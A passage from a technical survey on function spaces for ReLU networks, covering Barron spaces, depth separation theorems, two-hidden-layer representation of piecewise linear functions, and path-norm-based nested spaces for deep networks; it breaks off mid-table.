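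Together, these two facts imply that for some Lipschitz target, the mean squared error cannot fall faster than T^(−4/(d−2)). At that rate, with 100 input dimensions, halving the error would take about 24 million times as long. The result shows that the error is this large at arbitrarily late times, but not necessarily at all times, and E and Wojtowytsch list the stronger statement as an open problem. The hard target lies outside the Barron space, so the theorem does not settle how fast training converges on Barron functions.

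### Does the dimension hide in the norm?

To approximate a general Lipschitz function in dimension d to within error ε, a network may need a Barron norm of order ε^(−(d−2)/2). Even if a norm of this order is enough, the direct theorem then requires on the order of (norm/ε)² = ε^(−d) neurons, the same count as for a grid. The rate m^(−1/2) is independent of the dimension, but the growth of the norm brings back the full curse of dimensionality.

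The norm is not always large, though. Unused inputs do not add to it, so the guarantee is useful for targets that depend on only a few inputs.

Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, raises a different objection, that the usual derivatives may be the wrong ones to count. The classical rate m^(−s/d) already gives an error of m^(−1/2) for functions with s = d/2 derivatives. Functions that satisfy Barron's Fourier condition can have far fewer than d/2 derivatives in the usual sense, and Schavemaker accepts that in this sense they escape the curse.

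The alternative count starts by splitting a function into spherical harmonics, which play the role of sines and cosines on a sphere. An operator then differentiates each component along the radius and adds up the results. The norm is the largest absolute value of this sum along each line through the origin, integrated over all directions. For a whole number α ≥ 1, the operator multiplies high frequencies by a factor that grows like |ω|^(α + (d − 1)/2), so it acts like α + (d − 1)/2 derivatives. Schavemaker proves that this norm is at most ∫ |ω|^α |f̂(ω)| dω. Every function for which the norm is finite equals an infinitely wide network on every ball, with threshold neurons for α = 1 and ReLU neurons for α = 2.

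For α = 2 the count is (d + 3)/2 derivatives, and dividing by d gives 1/2 + 3/(2d), the sharp exponent for ReLU networks. For α = 1 the same calculation gives 1/2 + 1/(2d), Makovoz's exponent for sigmoidal networks. So in 100 dimensions, the dimension-free rate matches the classical rate for functions with 51.5 derivatives. This supports Schavemaker's reading and means the Barron ball is a much smaller class than the phrase "no curse of dimensionality" might suggest.

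The Barron ball still behaves differently from a classical smoothness class. A Sobolev ball with (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives has the same exponent, but a truncated Fourier series achieves it there with fixed features. On the Barron ball, only methods that adapt their features to the target reach it. The Barron ball also contains functions with kinks, which the Sobolev ball excludes. Schavemaker's theorem does not cover these functions because it assumes the Fourier condition.

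## What extra hidden layers make cheaper

A function space for deeper networks has to account for functions that a single hidden layer handles badly, and for how much an extra layer helps. The pyramid, for example, lies outside the Barron space, although a network with two hidden layers computes it with five neurons. A depth separation is a theorem that some function, or family of functions, requires far fewer neurons, much smaller weights or far fewer training samples with a deeper network than with a shallower one.

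### Folding an interval

The best-known separation needs only one input. Matus Telgarsky published it in 2016, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, builds it from the same tent map,

T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. As x crosses the first half, T(x) crosses the whole interval, so T(T(x)) goes up and down once there. It does the same on the second half. Each further application doubles the number of teeth. After k applications there are 2^k straight pieces with slopes ±2^k, and 2^k − 1 interior kinks. An application takes one hidden layer with two neurons, so the whole sawtooth takes 2k neurons.

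A two-layer network has at most one kink per neuron, so it needs 2^k − 1 neurons to equal the sawtooth. A network with H hidden layers of m neurons each has at most (m + 1)^H linear pieces. This is because, on any interval where all the inputs to a layer are linear, each of the layer's m neurons adds at most one kink, so the layer divides the interval into at most m + 1 parts.

Settling for an approximation saves little. The sawtooth crosses the level 1/2 exactly 2^k times, and between neighbouring crossings it forms a triangle of area 2^(−k)/4, alternately above and below the level. A function f with p pieces changes sides at most p times. While f stays on one side, every other triangle lies on the opposite side and adds at least its own area to the error. Adding up these areas gives an average error of at least 1/8 − (p + 1)/2^(k+2), which is at least 1/16 unless p ≥ 2^(k−2). For comparison,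 the constant 1/2 has an average error of 1/4. With k = 30, an error below 1/16 requires:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 268,435,455 | at least 268,435,455 |
| 2 | at least 16,383 | at least 32,766 |
| 3 | at least 645 | at least 1,935 |
| 5 | at least 48 | at least 240 |
| 30 | 2 are enough | 60, with no error at all |

The exponential saving requires the depth to grow with k. For a fixed number of hidden layers H, (m + 1)^H is only a polynomial in m, and a two-layer network can produce that many pieces using as many neurons as pieces.

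### Two layers against three in high dimension

When the input dimension is large, adding one hidden layer can exponentially reduce the number of neurons needed to approximate a function. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved this in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) for an oscillating function that depends only on |x|, using the mean squared error under a particular probability density on d-dimensional space.

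Three layers are enough because |x|² = x_1² + … + x_d² is a sum of functions of one variable. The first hidden layer approximates each square by a piecewise linear function, and the second applies a one-variable function to the sum. Both steps take a number of neurons polynomial in d.

The lower bound uses the Fourier transform. A neuron depends on x only through w·x, so its transform is concentrated on the line through the origin in the direction of w. Eldan and Shamir write the input density as φ², where φ is the Fourier transform of the indicator function of a ball. The mean squared error between a network f and the target g is then the integral of (fφ − gφ)². Multiplying by φ thickens each neuron's line into a tube with the radius of the ball, so if f has m neurons, the transform of fφ is confined to m tubes. The transform of gφ spreads evenly over all directions, and a fixed share of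 it lies at more than twice the ball's radius from the origin. With 100 inputs, one tube covers about 10^(−31) of the sphere at that distance. A two-layer network therefore cannot match almost any of this share unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs d.

Amit Daniely gave a second example in 2017. Its input is a pair of unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions, and the target function applies a fast oscillation to x·x′. The lower bound on the two-layer network's width assumes that its weights are at most 2^d.

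### From neurons to weights and samples

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) measures networks by their weights, because a neuron count is not very informative for function spaces whose members may be infinitely wide. The representation cost of f at depth L, written R_L(f), is computed from the squares of both weights and biases and divided by L.

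The main tool is the sampling argument from Barron's theorem. It shows that a two-layer network of any width with cost R lies within ε of one with about 3R²/ε² neurons and no weight above 2√R. If Daniely's function had a low-cost two-layer approximation, it would also have a narrow one, which Daniely's theorem rules out. The cost R_2 must therefore be exponential. A three-layer network with polynomially many neurons and polynomially large weights, however, has a polynomial cost R_3.

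Exponentially large weights are not a computational obstacle in themselves, since they can be written down in polynomially many bits. Parkinson and colleagues therefore asked how many samples networks of each depth need. Their target is a sawtooth with 3d cycles in [−1, 1], applied to √d x·x′. They considered two-layer networks for which neither training error nor R_2 can be reduced without increasing the other, and they let the choice among these networks depend on the true target. With probability at least 1/2, some two-layer network fits all n samples exactly with R_2 at most 32√2 n^((d+3)/(d−1)), so the chosen network's R_2 is no larger than this. Unless n is exponential in d, that R_2 is too small for the network to approximate the target.

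Three-layer networks approximate this target at a cost of order d^(5/2). For networks of cost M, the gap between training and test error is of order M³/√n, so order d^15/ε² samples are enough for a squared error of ε. For d = 10, that is 10^15/ε² samples before constants. The theorem separates growth rates but does not predict realistic sample sizes.

| Target | What is counted | Cheap | Expensive |
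|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth with 2^k pieces | neurons | 2k, with k hidden layers | at least 2^(k−2) − 1, with one hidden layer |
| Eldan and Shamir's radial function | neurons | polynomial in d, with three layers | exponential in d, with two layers |
| Daniely's function | neurons | polynomial in d, divided by ε, with three layers | 2 to a power of order d log d, with two layers |
| Daniely's function | squared weights | polynomial in d, divided by ε, with three layers | 2 to a power of order d log d, with two layers |
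| Sawtooth of √d x·x′ | training samples | order d^15/ε², with three layers | 2 to a power of order d, with two layers |

In the last four rows, the two-layer lower bounds already hold for a small constant error.

If two-layer networks can learn a target from polynomially many samples, so can three-layer networks, because an extra layer can pass its input through unchanged with modest overhead. However, the bound on the three-layer sample size grows roughly like the sixth power of the two-layer sample size when d is large.

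All these targets oscillate faster as d grows. Parkinson and colleagues describe separation for targets with a bounded Lipschitz constant as an open problem, so it is unclear whether a third layer ever helps this much with functions of moderate slope.

### Why the proofs stop at small depths

In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020), Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir explained why nobody had proved that some functions need exponentially more neurons with five layers than with six. They connected ReLU networks to threshold circuits, whose gates take zeros and ones as input and return 1 if a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold.

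Suppose a function has polynomial-size networks of some constant depth, but polynomial-size networks of depth k cannot approximate it. Rounding the inputs to finitely many digits turns computing the function into a task on bits, which a polynomial-size threshold circuit of some larger constant depth can do if the original network's weights are not too large. Vardi and Shamir removed this condition by showing that a polynomial-size network of constant depth k′, whatever its weights, can be replaced by a polynomial-size network of depth 3k′ + 3 with polynomially bounded weights.

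If a threshold circuit of depth k − 2 could also do the task, a network of depth k could imitate it. The network's first hidden layer would extract the digits of the inputs, the next k − 2 layers would simulate the gates, and the output layer would add up the digits of the answer. The depth separation would rule out such a network, and would therefore prove that some function with polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth has none of depth k − 2.

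Circuit theorists had sought such lower bounds for decades. Vardi and Shamir concluded that proving separations beyond depth 4 runs into these open problems and the natural-proofs barrier. Under that barrier, a large family of lower-bound arguments would, if they worked, also break standard cryptography. The barrier does not apply to the sawtooth because its exponential gap requires a depth that grows.

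### Exact representation and the maximum

Another question is which functions a network of fixed depth and unlimited width can represent exactly. Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, and every such function is the output of a ReLU network of some depth. Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that every such function of d inputs is a sum of terms ±max(ℓ_1, …, ℓ_(d+1)), where each ℓ_i is affine. The depth needed to compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers is therefore enough to represent all of these functions.

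One hidden layer can compute max(a, b) = a + σ(b − a). A network can therefore find the maximum of n numbers with ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, where ⌈t⌉ means t rounded up, by taking the maximum of each pair, then pairing the results, and so on. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network can use fewer. Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu had already shown that three numbers need two hidden layers, and Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho later proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights.

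The conjecture is false for general weights. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, one fewer than the tournament. If the numbers are t, u, u′, v and v′, twice their maximum equals

Q + [P(u) + P(u′) + P(v) + P(v′)] − [R(u, v) + R(u, v′) + R(u′, v) + R(u′, v′)],

where

- Q = max(2t, u + u′, v + v′);
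- P(u) = max(2t, u + u′, max(u, v) + max(u, v′));
- R(u, v) = max(Q, u + v), which is a maximum of four numbers.

The other P and R terms follow by exchanging u with u′, v with v′, or the pair u, u′ with the pair v, v′. If u is the largest number, P(u) equals 2u and the remaining terms cancel in pairs: P(u′) with R(u′, v), P(v) with R(u, v), P(v′) with R(u, v′), and Q with R(u′, v′). If t is the largest, all nine terms equal 2t. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that ⌈log₃(d − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough to represent every piecewise linear function of d ≥ 3 variables.

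In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* used an exact computer search to extend the two-layer trick to 12 numbers. Two hidden layers (three layers of weights) were then known to suffice for every piecewise linear function of up to 11 variables. In August, *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* pointed out that nobody knew of a function that needed more than two hidden layers.

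Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved in October that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise linear function in every dimension. For functions of 100 variables, the upper bound on the number of hidden layers needed fell from 7 to 6, then to 4, and then to 2.

Their proof represents functions as polytopes. A polytope P represents the function h_P(x), the largest value of p·x over points p in P. The simplex whose corners are the n unit vectors represents the maximum of n numbers, and the segment from a to b represents max(a·x, b·x). Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one polytope to every point of the other, and taking their maximum corresponds to taking the convex hull of both polytopes. The basic shape with two hidden layers is a pyramid over a parallelepiped, which Brunck and colleagues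 call a paramid.

Cutting a polytope into pieces costs no depth. If A and B together form a convex polytope, its function is h_A + h_B − h_(A∩B), and a similar formula holds for more pieces. The combinatorial version of the proof uses this in three steps:

1. Enlarge the simplex n times, shift it by one unit in every coordinate, and cut it along the hyperplanes x_i = 0. Exactly n of the pieces are copies of the original simplex. Every other piece is a sum of simplices of lower dimension. For n = 3, the pieces are three triangles and three parallelograms.
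2. Cover the enlarged simplex with n!·2^(n−2) paramids, counted with signs. The signs cancel so that each of the n copies receives the same total weight, (n − 1)! up to sign.
3. Divide by n!. This writes the maximum of n numbers as a combination of paramids plus maxima of fewer numbers, and induction takes care of the latter.

Claude Code, running the model Opus 5.5, formalised this version in the proof assistant Lean.

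Ongie and Parhi used the pyramid to show that the function space induced by weight decay is strictly larger at depth 3 than at depth 2. No piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces can separate depths 3 and 4 in this way because, by the theorem, each one is a finite three-layer network and so has finite norm. Distinguishing the deeper spaces requires comparing the sizes of the norms or using functions that no finite network represents.

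### The price of two hidden layers

The shallow representation can be very large. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplified the construction for the maximum of N numbers and gave exact widths, which are of order N² in the first hidden layer and 2 to a power of order N log N in the second. The table compares these widths with those of a tournament network that uses three neurons for each pairwise maximum and two to carry a number forward.

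| Numbers | Tournament: hidden layers | Tournament: neurons | Zimmermann: first layer | Zimmermann: second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 9,702 |
| 12 | 4 | 35 | 79 | about 4.6 × 10^15 |

Zimmermann's widths are upper bounds, and the formula above for five numbers is far smaller. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves lower bounds on width.

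The number of hidden layers needed also depends on the precision of the weights. The formula for the maximum of five numbers needs only two hidden layers because it can divide by 2, whereas networks with integer weights need three. Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert extended the integer result: if a prime q divides none of the weights' denominators, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least log_q n hidden layers. In a network with two hidden layers, every prime below √n must therefore divide at least one of the denominators. For 10,000 numbers, this means that any common denominator of the weights is at least about 2.3 × 10^36, the product of these primes.

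Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, measures the total length of the network's description, including every digit of every weight. None of the three existing constructions with two hidden layers is known to keep this length polynomial in n. Myrisiotis achieves polynomial length with on the order of log n/log log n hidden layers, which is fewer than the tournament uses but still grows with n.

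The deep network's advantage on the sawtooth also depends on how we measure network size. For k = 30, its squared weights, excluding biases, add up to 1,182, against at least 4.6 × 10^18 for any two-layer network. But the path norm multiplies the weights along each path, so it is exponential in k for the deep network. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) used a norm that equals the path norm for ReLU networks. They proved that for functions of one variable, any number of extra layers enlarges the unit ball by at most a fixed constant factor. So although a deep network can represent the sawtooth with few neurons and a small sum of squared weights, the sawtooth's norm is large at every depth.

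## Why the two-layer construction does not extend directly to deep networks

A deep network's advantage on the sawtooth depends on how we measure its size, so a theory of depth needs an agreed measure. The Barron norm serves as that measure for two-layer networks. In 2020, E and colleagues proposed counterparts for networks with more hidden layers and called the multi-layer norm "a promising candidate". But they also said that one of the most pressing open problems was whether their spaces were the right ones for such networks.

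In *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* (2025), Heeringa, Spek and Brune still described the choice of function space for deep networks as a key open question. In 2026, Nakhleh and Nowak called the existing theory highly fragmented because the proposed norms correspond to very different penalties on the weights.

### What a satisfactory space should deliver

The Barron space has six properties that one would like to keep:

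- It has a real norm, so fitting data with a convex loss plus a multiple of the norm is a convex problem over functions.
- It has a direct theorem whose rate does not depend on the input dimension d.
- It has an inverse theorem.
- It has a sample bound, from the Rademacher complexity, that grows only like √(log d) with the dimension.
- It has a representer theorem with about N neurons for N data points.
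- It matches the penalty used in training, since weight decay that includes the biases leads to the same functions.

E and colleagues ask for the direct theorem, the inverse theorem and the sample bound. They do not require a true norm and would accept different quantities for the approximation error and the sample bound. Heeringa and colleagues want a Banach space with a representer theorem, preferably for all common activation functions.

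Together, the direct theorem and the sample bound imply that a suitably penalised fit has squared test error at most ‖f‖²/m + ‖f‖/√n, up to constants and logarithms. With ‖f‖ = 10, m = 10,000 neurons and n = 1,000,000 samples, each term is 0.01.

The sample bound also limits how large the space can be. When Barron functions of norm t approximate the worst Lipschitz functions of d inputs, the error can fall no faster than t^(−2/(d−2)). E and colleagues state this limit for any Banach space whose unit ball has Rademacher complexity of order 1/√n on random points in the cube, however deep the networks behind it. With 100 inputs, halving the error at that rate takes a norm about 5.6 × 10^14 times as large. A good space for deep networks must therefore still exclude most Lipschitz functions or give them enormous norms.

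Even two-layer networks have more than one possible infinite-width limit. *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* describes the Barron space as a natural model but not the only one, because the limit a wide network approaches depends partly on its initial weights.

### A deep network is linear only in its last layer

A two-layer network of any width has the form

f_μ(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b),

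where the signed measure μ says how much weight each neuron carries. The formula is linear in μ. Averaging two measures averages the two functions, and the total weight of the average is at most the average of the total weights. This is why the unit ball is convex.

A single neuron in a second hidden layer that takes f_μ as input outputs σ(f_μ(x)), and averaging the measures no longer averages these functions. For example, let μ put weight 1 on the neuron σ(x_1), and let ν = −μ. The outputs are σ(x_1) and 0, which average to σ(x_1)/2, but the average of μ and ν is the zero measure, whose output is 0.

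We can still average two deep networks by running them side by side and halving the weights of the last layer. Whether the result stays in the unit ball depends on the penalty. Under the path norm it does, because no path crosses from one network to the other, so the path norm of the combined network is the average of their path norms. A penalty on squared weights behaves differently, as the scaling calculation below shows.

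The nonlinearity also breaks the sampling argument behind the direct theorem. In a two-layer network, the average of m randomly drawn neurons is correct in expectation. Suppose a second-layer neuron should receive the input 0 at some point x, and so output 0, but instead receives a sampled average with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1/√m. The ReLU sets negative errors to 0 and keeps positive ones, so the average output is about 0.4/√m, or 0.04 for m = 100. Adding more second-layer neurons of the same kind does not reduce this bias, because it always has the same sign, so reducing it requires a better approximation of the first layer.

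For networks with two hidden layers, E and colleagues give a direct theorem with an error of order 1/√m, but the network uses m² neurons in the first hidden layer and m in the second. With m = 100, there are a million weights between the two layers. They point out that a middle layer approximates a conditional expectation for each neuron of the next layer, so a larger number of parameters is natural. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

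### Applying the ReLU can lead out of the Barron space

A neuron in the second hidden layer applies σ to a Barron function. If the result were always a Barron function, extra layers would add no new functions and the Barron space would serve for every depth. The function

1 − |x_1| − |x_2| = σ(1) − σ(x_1) − σ(−x_1) − σ(x_2) − σ(−x_2)

has a path norm of 5. Its positive part is the pyramid, which is not a Barron function on the disk of radius 2 because its folds end inside the disk. One more neuron is therefore enough to leave the space. E and colleagues give a curved example, |1 − |x||, the distance from x to the unit sphere, which is also a composition of two Barron functions.

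This cannot happen with one input. Suppose f is a Barron function on an interval, so its slope has finite total variation. Cutting off the negative part adds a corner wherever f crosses zero. If f is positive between two neighbouring crossings, its slope is positive at the first and negative at the second, so the slope already varies by at least as much as the two new corners add. The cut therefore at most doubles the total variation, apart from a bounded contribution at the ends of the interval.

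Some larger spaces are closed under composition with the ReLU. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) considers adding a layer on top of an arbitrary function space. Starting from the Lipschitz functions gives the Lipschitz functions back, because every f equals σ(f) − σ(−f), and the norm changes by at most a factor of 2. But the number of samples required for the Lipschitz ball grows exponentially in d, so this choice loses the sample bound. The alternative is a sequence of spaces, one for each depth, with each space built from the one before.

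### Squared weights scale differently from the output

Multiplying every weight of a depth-L ReLU network without biases by a > 0 multiplies the output by a^L, because each layer contributes one factor of a. It multiplies the sum of squared weights by a² at every depth.

| Depth L | Output if every weight doubles | Squared weights if every weight doubles | Squared weights needed to double the output |
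|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 4 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4 times | 1.15 times |

A norm must double when the function doubles. The sum of squared weights doubles with the function only at depth 2, where weight decay that excludes the biases gives what *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks* (2022) calls the Barron semi-norm.

For example, a chain of single neurons represents cσ(x) with weights whose product is c. The penalty, the sum of their squares, is smallest when all the weights are equal. At depth 2, this least penalty is 2c. At depth 4 it is 4√c, so it rises only from 4 to 40 when c goes from 1 to 100. Dividing by 4 and squaring gives back c. In general, if R is the least penalty at depth L, then (R/L)^(L/2) scales linearly with the function.

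The root repairs the scaling but not the triangle inequality. If two functions f and g each have a least penalty of 4 at depth 4, each has size (4/4)² = 1. Running their networks side by side represents f + g with a penalty of 8, which gives a size of (8/4)² = 4, whereas a norm would allow at most 2. At depth 2, the same calculation starts from penalties of 2 and gives (2 + 2)/2 = 2, which satisfies the inequality. A network with a smaller penalty sometimes exists for f + g, but not always, since Ongie and Parhi proved that the unit ball is not convex at depths above 2 for networks with at least two inputs and two outputs. No norm can therefore match weight decay exactly for such networks.

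Replacing squared weights by a sum of one norm per layer leads to the same difficulty, because scaling all the weights by a multiplies the sum by a but the output by a^L. Nakhleh and Nowak treat this as a reason to prefer a real norm. A real norm grows in proportion to the function, so compounding a rescaling across layers gives no advantage, and any growth of the unit ball with depth must come from repeating the nonlinearity. However, people train deep networks with weight decay, which does favor compounded rescaling, so a theory based on a real norm describes a different preference among functions from the one used in training.

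### What a middle-layer neuron is

In a two-layer network with d-dimensional inputs, each hidden neuron has d weights and a bias, however wide the network is. Networks of every width can therefore be represented by measures on the same (d + 1)-dimensional space, and the proof of the inverse theorem takes its limit there. A neuron in the second hidden layer has one weight for every neuron in the first, so its number of parameters grows with the width of the first layer. There is then no fixed parameter space in which to take a limit. Reordering the first-layer neurons also reorders these weights without changing what the second-layer neuron computes.

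One way out is to identify the neuron with the function g(x) that it receives as input. E and Wojtowytsch then write

f(x) = ∫ σ(g(x)) dμ(g),

where μ is a signed measure on the unit ball of a function space X. If X is the space of affine functions, the result is the Barron space. For the limit argument to work, they require functions in the unit ball of X to have a common Lipschitz bound, and they require the ball to contain all its uniform limits. Every sequence in the ball then has a uniformly convergent subsequence. This replaces the closed and bounded set of weights in the two-layer proof.

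Another way is to label the neurons of each layer by numbers θ between 0 and 1, with a weight function a(θ_2, θ_1) between consecutive layers. Sums over neurons become integrals over labels, and the path norm becomes an integral over all paths of labels. To add two networks, one can squeeze the labels of the first into (0, 1/2) and those of the second into (1/2, 1). A finite set of labels cannot be squeezed into half of itself, so networks of a fixed finite width do not form a vector space.

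In a network, every second-layer neuron uses the same first layer, but under the measure on functions, each second-layer neuron can have its own, so the connections form a tree. Copying the shared neurons turns any finite network into such a tree with the same output and path norm. With 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and biases only in the first layer, the network has 1,102,000 parameters and the tree has 102,001,000.

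The copying is harmless for approximation under a path-norm bound. But E and Wojtowytsch stress that it makes a large difference to gradient descent, which updates a shared weight once for all the neurons that use it. It also affects weight decay, because the penalty includes the square of each first-layer weight once for the network but 1,000 times for the tree.

In the limit of infinite width, networks with labels and trees might not represent the same functions. A network with labels has a single distribution of first-layer weights, which can give positive mass to only countably many neurons. The Barron space contains uncountably many neurons, one for each direction and bias, and a tree can use all of them. E and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether this restriction on the first layer makes the final space smaller.

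### Neuron counts and weight sizes rank functions differently

Many depth separation results are stated in terms of neuron counts, while a function-space norm measures the size of the weights. The table compares neuron counts and weight sizes for three functions. It leaves out biases and measures the weights into each first-layer neuron by their Euclidean length. The sum of squares is computed with weights balanced between the layers for the two-layer networks, and with the tent-map weights for the deep network.

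| Function and network | Neurons | Path norm | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000σ(x_1), two layers | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| \|x\| with 100 inputs, two layers | infinitely many | about 25 | about 50 |
| Sawtooth with 1,024 pieces, two layers | 1,024 | 2,096,128 | 4,192,256 |
| The same sawtooth, ten hidden layers | 20 | 60,466,176 | 382 |

The single steep neuron is the simplest function by neuron count and |x| the most complex, but |x| is the simplest by path norm. The deep sawtooth network has a large path norm because each tent map multiplies the path norm by 6 while only doubling the steepest slope.

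The number of neurons is the right measure of how much computation a network takes to run. It does not give a norm, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles the function but leaves the number of neurons unchanged. Nakhleh and Nowak also argue that when a network has many more parameters than data points, we may learn little from its size about which functions training favours. Showing that one architecture needs many more neurons than another to approximate some function therefore does not show that the corresponding function spaces differ.

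### Which requirement each candidate gives up

Heeringa and colleagues sorted the earlier proposals into three families (nested Barron spaces, hierarchies of kernel spaces, and compositions of shallow spaces) and concluded that none had all the properties they wanted. They proposed composing kernels instead of functions. The table also includes the space that weight decay induces and the flow-induced spaces for residual networks, whose layers add a small correction to their input.

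| Candidate | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Nested spaces with a path norm | the match with weight decay, and small widths in the representer theorem |
| The space induced by weight decay | a real norm |
| Compositions of shallow spaces | a normed vector space, and the usual architecture, since composing adds a bottleneck layer |
| Hierarchies of kernel spaces | a real norm |
| Chains of kernels | separate inner weights for each function: on a finite data set, all functions in one space use the same weights except in the last layer |
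| Flow-induced spaces | a single quantity for approximation and samples, and a proof that the "norms" are norms |

Heeringa and colleagues criticised nested spaces for covering only the ReLU, but Nakhleh and Nowak have since extended them to many other common activations. The widths are still a problem, because the representer theorem of Nakhleh and Nowak allows up to N^(L−ℓ) neurons in hidden layer ℓ. For N = 1,000 data points and depth L = 4, this is a billion neurons in the first hidden layer, compared with 1,000 per layer for chains of kernels. Nobody knows whether nested spaces need such wide layers, and Nakhleh and Nowak list improving the bound as an open question.

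## Spaces built by nesting layers under a path norm

The most direct way to extend the Barron space to deeper networks is to repeat its construction. The neurons of a two-layer network apply the ReLU to affine functions, while those in the last hidden layer of a three-layer network apply it to Barron functions. One can therefore take the ReLUs of all Barron functions of norm at most one as a new set of neurons, form their weighted averages, and repeat this for each further layer.

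### The construction

Let B_1 be the set of affine functions w·x + b on a bounded domain whose weights and bias stay within fixed limits, for example ‖w‖₁ + |b| ≤ 1. For L ≥ 2, take all sums

v_1 σ(f_1) + … + v_K σ(f_K), with every f_k in B_(L−1) and |v_1| + … + |v_K| ≤ 1.

These sums and their uniform limits make up B_L, the closed convex hull of the functions σ(f) and −σ(f). The norm ‖f‖_L is the smallest factor by which B_L must be enlarged to contain f, and V_L is the space of functions with finite norm. V_2 is the Barron space. Every B_L is convex and contains −f whenever it contains f, so ‖f‖_L is a true norm at every depth.

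Nakhleh and Nowak define the spaces in this way. E and Wojtowytsch had defined them in 2020 by the integral f = ∫ σ(g) dμ(g) over the unit ball of the previous space, and called them neural tree spaces. For the ReLU, the two norms agree if both measure the first-layer weights in the same way. It also makes no difference whether one takes limits after every layer or only after the last.

Adding a layer never raises a function's norm, because the ReLU satisfies σ(σ(f)) = σ(f). If f is in B_1, then σ(f) is in B_2, so σ(f) = σ(σ(f)) is also in B_3. B_3 therefore contains all the functions from which we built B_2, and hence all of B_2. The same argument applies at every depth.

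### Reading off a bound from the weights

The pyramid p = σ(g), with g = 1 − |x_1| − |x_2|, shows how the norm relates to the weights of a network. The path norm of g is 5, so g/5 lies in B_2 and σ(g/5) lies in B_3. Since p = 5σ(g/5), the pyramid has norm at most 5 at depth 3, although its two-layer norm on a large enough disk is infinite.

The same step works for any ReLU network. Starting from the first layer, we divide the weights into each hidden neuron by the sum of their absolute values, so that the absolute values add up to 1, and multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by that sum. At the end, the absolute output weights add up to the path norm of the original network. So ‖f‖_L is at most the path norm of any depth-L network that computes f. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro studied the path norm in 2015 as a way to control network complexity.

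E and Wojtowytsch also prove a rule for compositions. Suppose each component of f has norm at most M, with M ≥ 1, and g has norm at most G on the range of f. Then g(f(x)) has norm at most GM in the space whose number of hidden layers is the sum of the two. This brings in several functions that the Barron space excludes:

- The distance to the unit ball, σ(|x| − 1), has norm at most 2d + 1 at depth 3, because |x| has Barron norm at most 2d. The pyramid in d variables has the same bound.
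- The maximum or minimum of two Barron functions lies in V_3.
- So does the product of two Barron functions, by the identity uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4. A square is a Barron function of one variable on a bounded interval. For σ(x_1)σ(x_2) on the square [−1, 1]², writing each square as an integral of ReLUs gives a norm of at most 5.5.

### The approximation theorems and their widths

The inverse theorem also holds for V_L, with no condition on the widths. If depth-L networks with path norm at most Q converge to f in mean absolute error, then f agrees on the support of the data with a function in V_L of norm at most Q.

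The direct theorem needs very wide layers. Let H = L − 1 be the number of hidden layers, and let the inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d. For every f in V_L and every m, E and Wojtowytsch construct a network with path norm at most ‖f‖_L and a root-mean-square error of at most

3H‖f‖_L/√m.

It has m neurons in the last hidden layer, m² in the one before, and so on up to m^H in the first.

The construction starts from the output. After scaling to norm 1, f is a limit of averages of functions ±σ(g) with g in B_(L−1), and averaging m of them drawn at random gives an error of at most 3/√m. A separate network then approximates each of the m functions g with error 3(H − 1)/√m. Since the ReLU does not magnify errors and the last layer averages over its m neurons, the total error is at most 3H/√m. Placing the m subnetworks side by side multiplies the width of each of their layers by m.

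For a function of norm 1 with 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, the theorem gives:

| Hidden layers | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Neurons in the first | Weights in the network | Weights without the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 91,800 | 91,800 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1.3 × 10^7 | 4.8 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 5.3 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 5.4 × 10^13 |

Most of the weights are zero because the subnetworks share no neurons. In terms of the total number M of weights, the error falls like M^(−1/(4H−2)), which is M^(−1/2) for one hidden layer and M^(−1/10) for three. The rate does not depend on d, but it slows with depth, which E and Wojtowytsch call a "curse of depth". They suspected that no better rate exists, because the complexity of the balls should grow with depth.

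### How complex the deep balls are

Their first estimate did grow quickly. Each layer doubled the bound on the Rademacher complexity, giving 2^H √(2 log(2d + 2)/n) for n samples. For the ReLU, Nakhleh and Nowak have the bound

2C √((L log 2 + log(d + 1))/n),

where C depends only on the domain and the limits on the first layer. With C = 1, a million samples and 100 inputs, the two bounds compare as follows:

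| Depth | Bound that doubles with each layer | Bound that grows like √L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0065 | 0.0049 |
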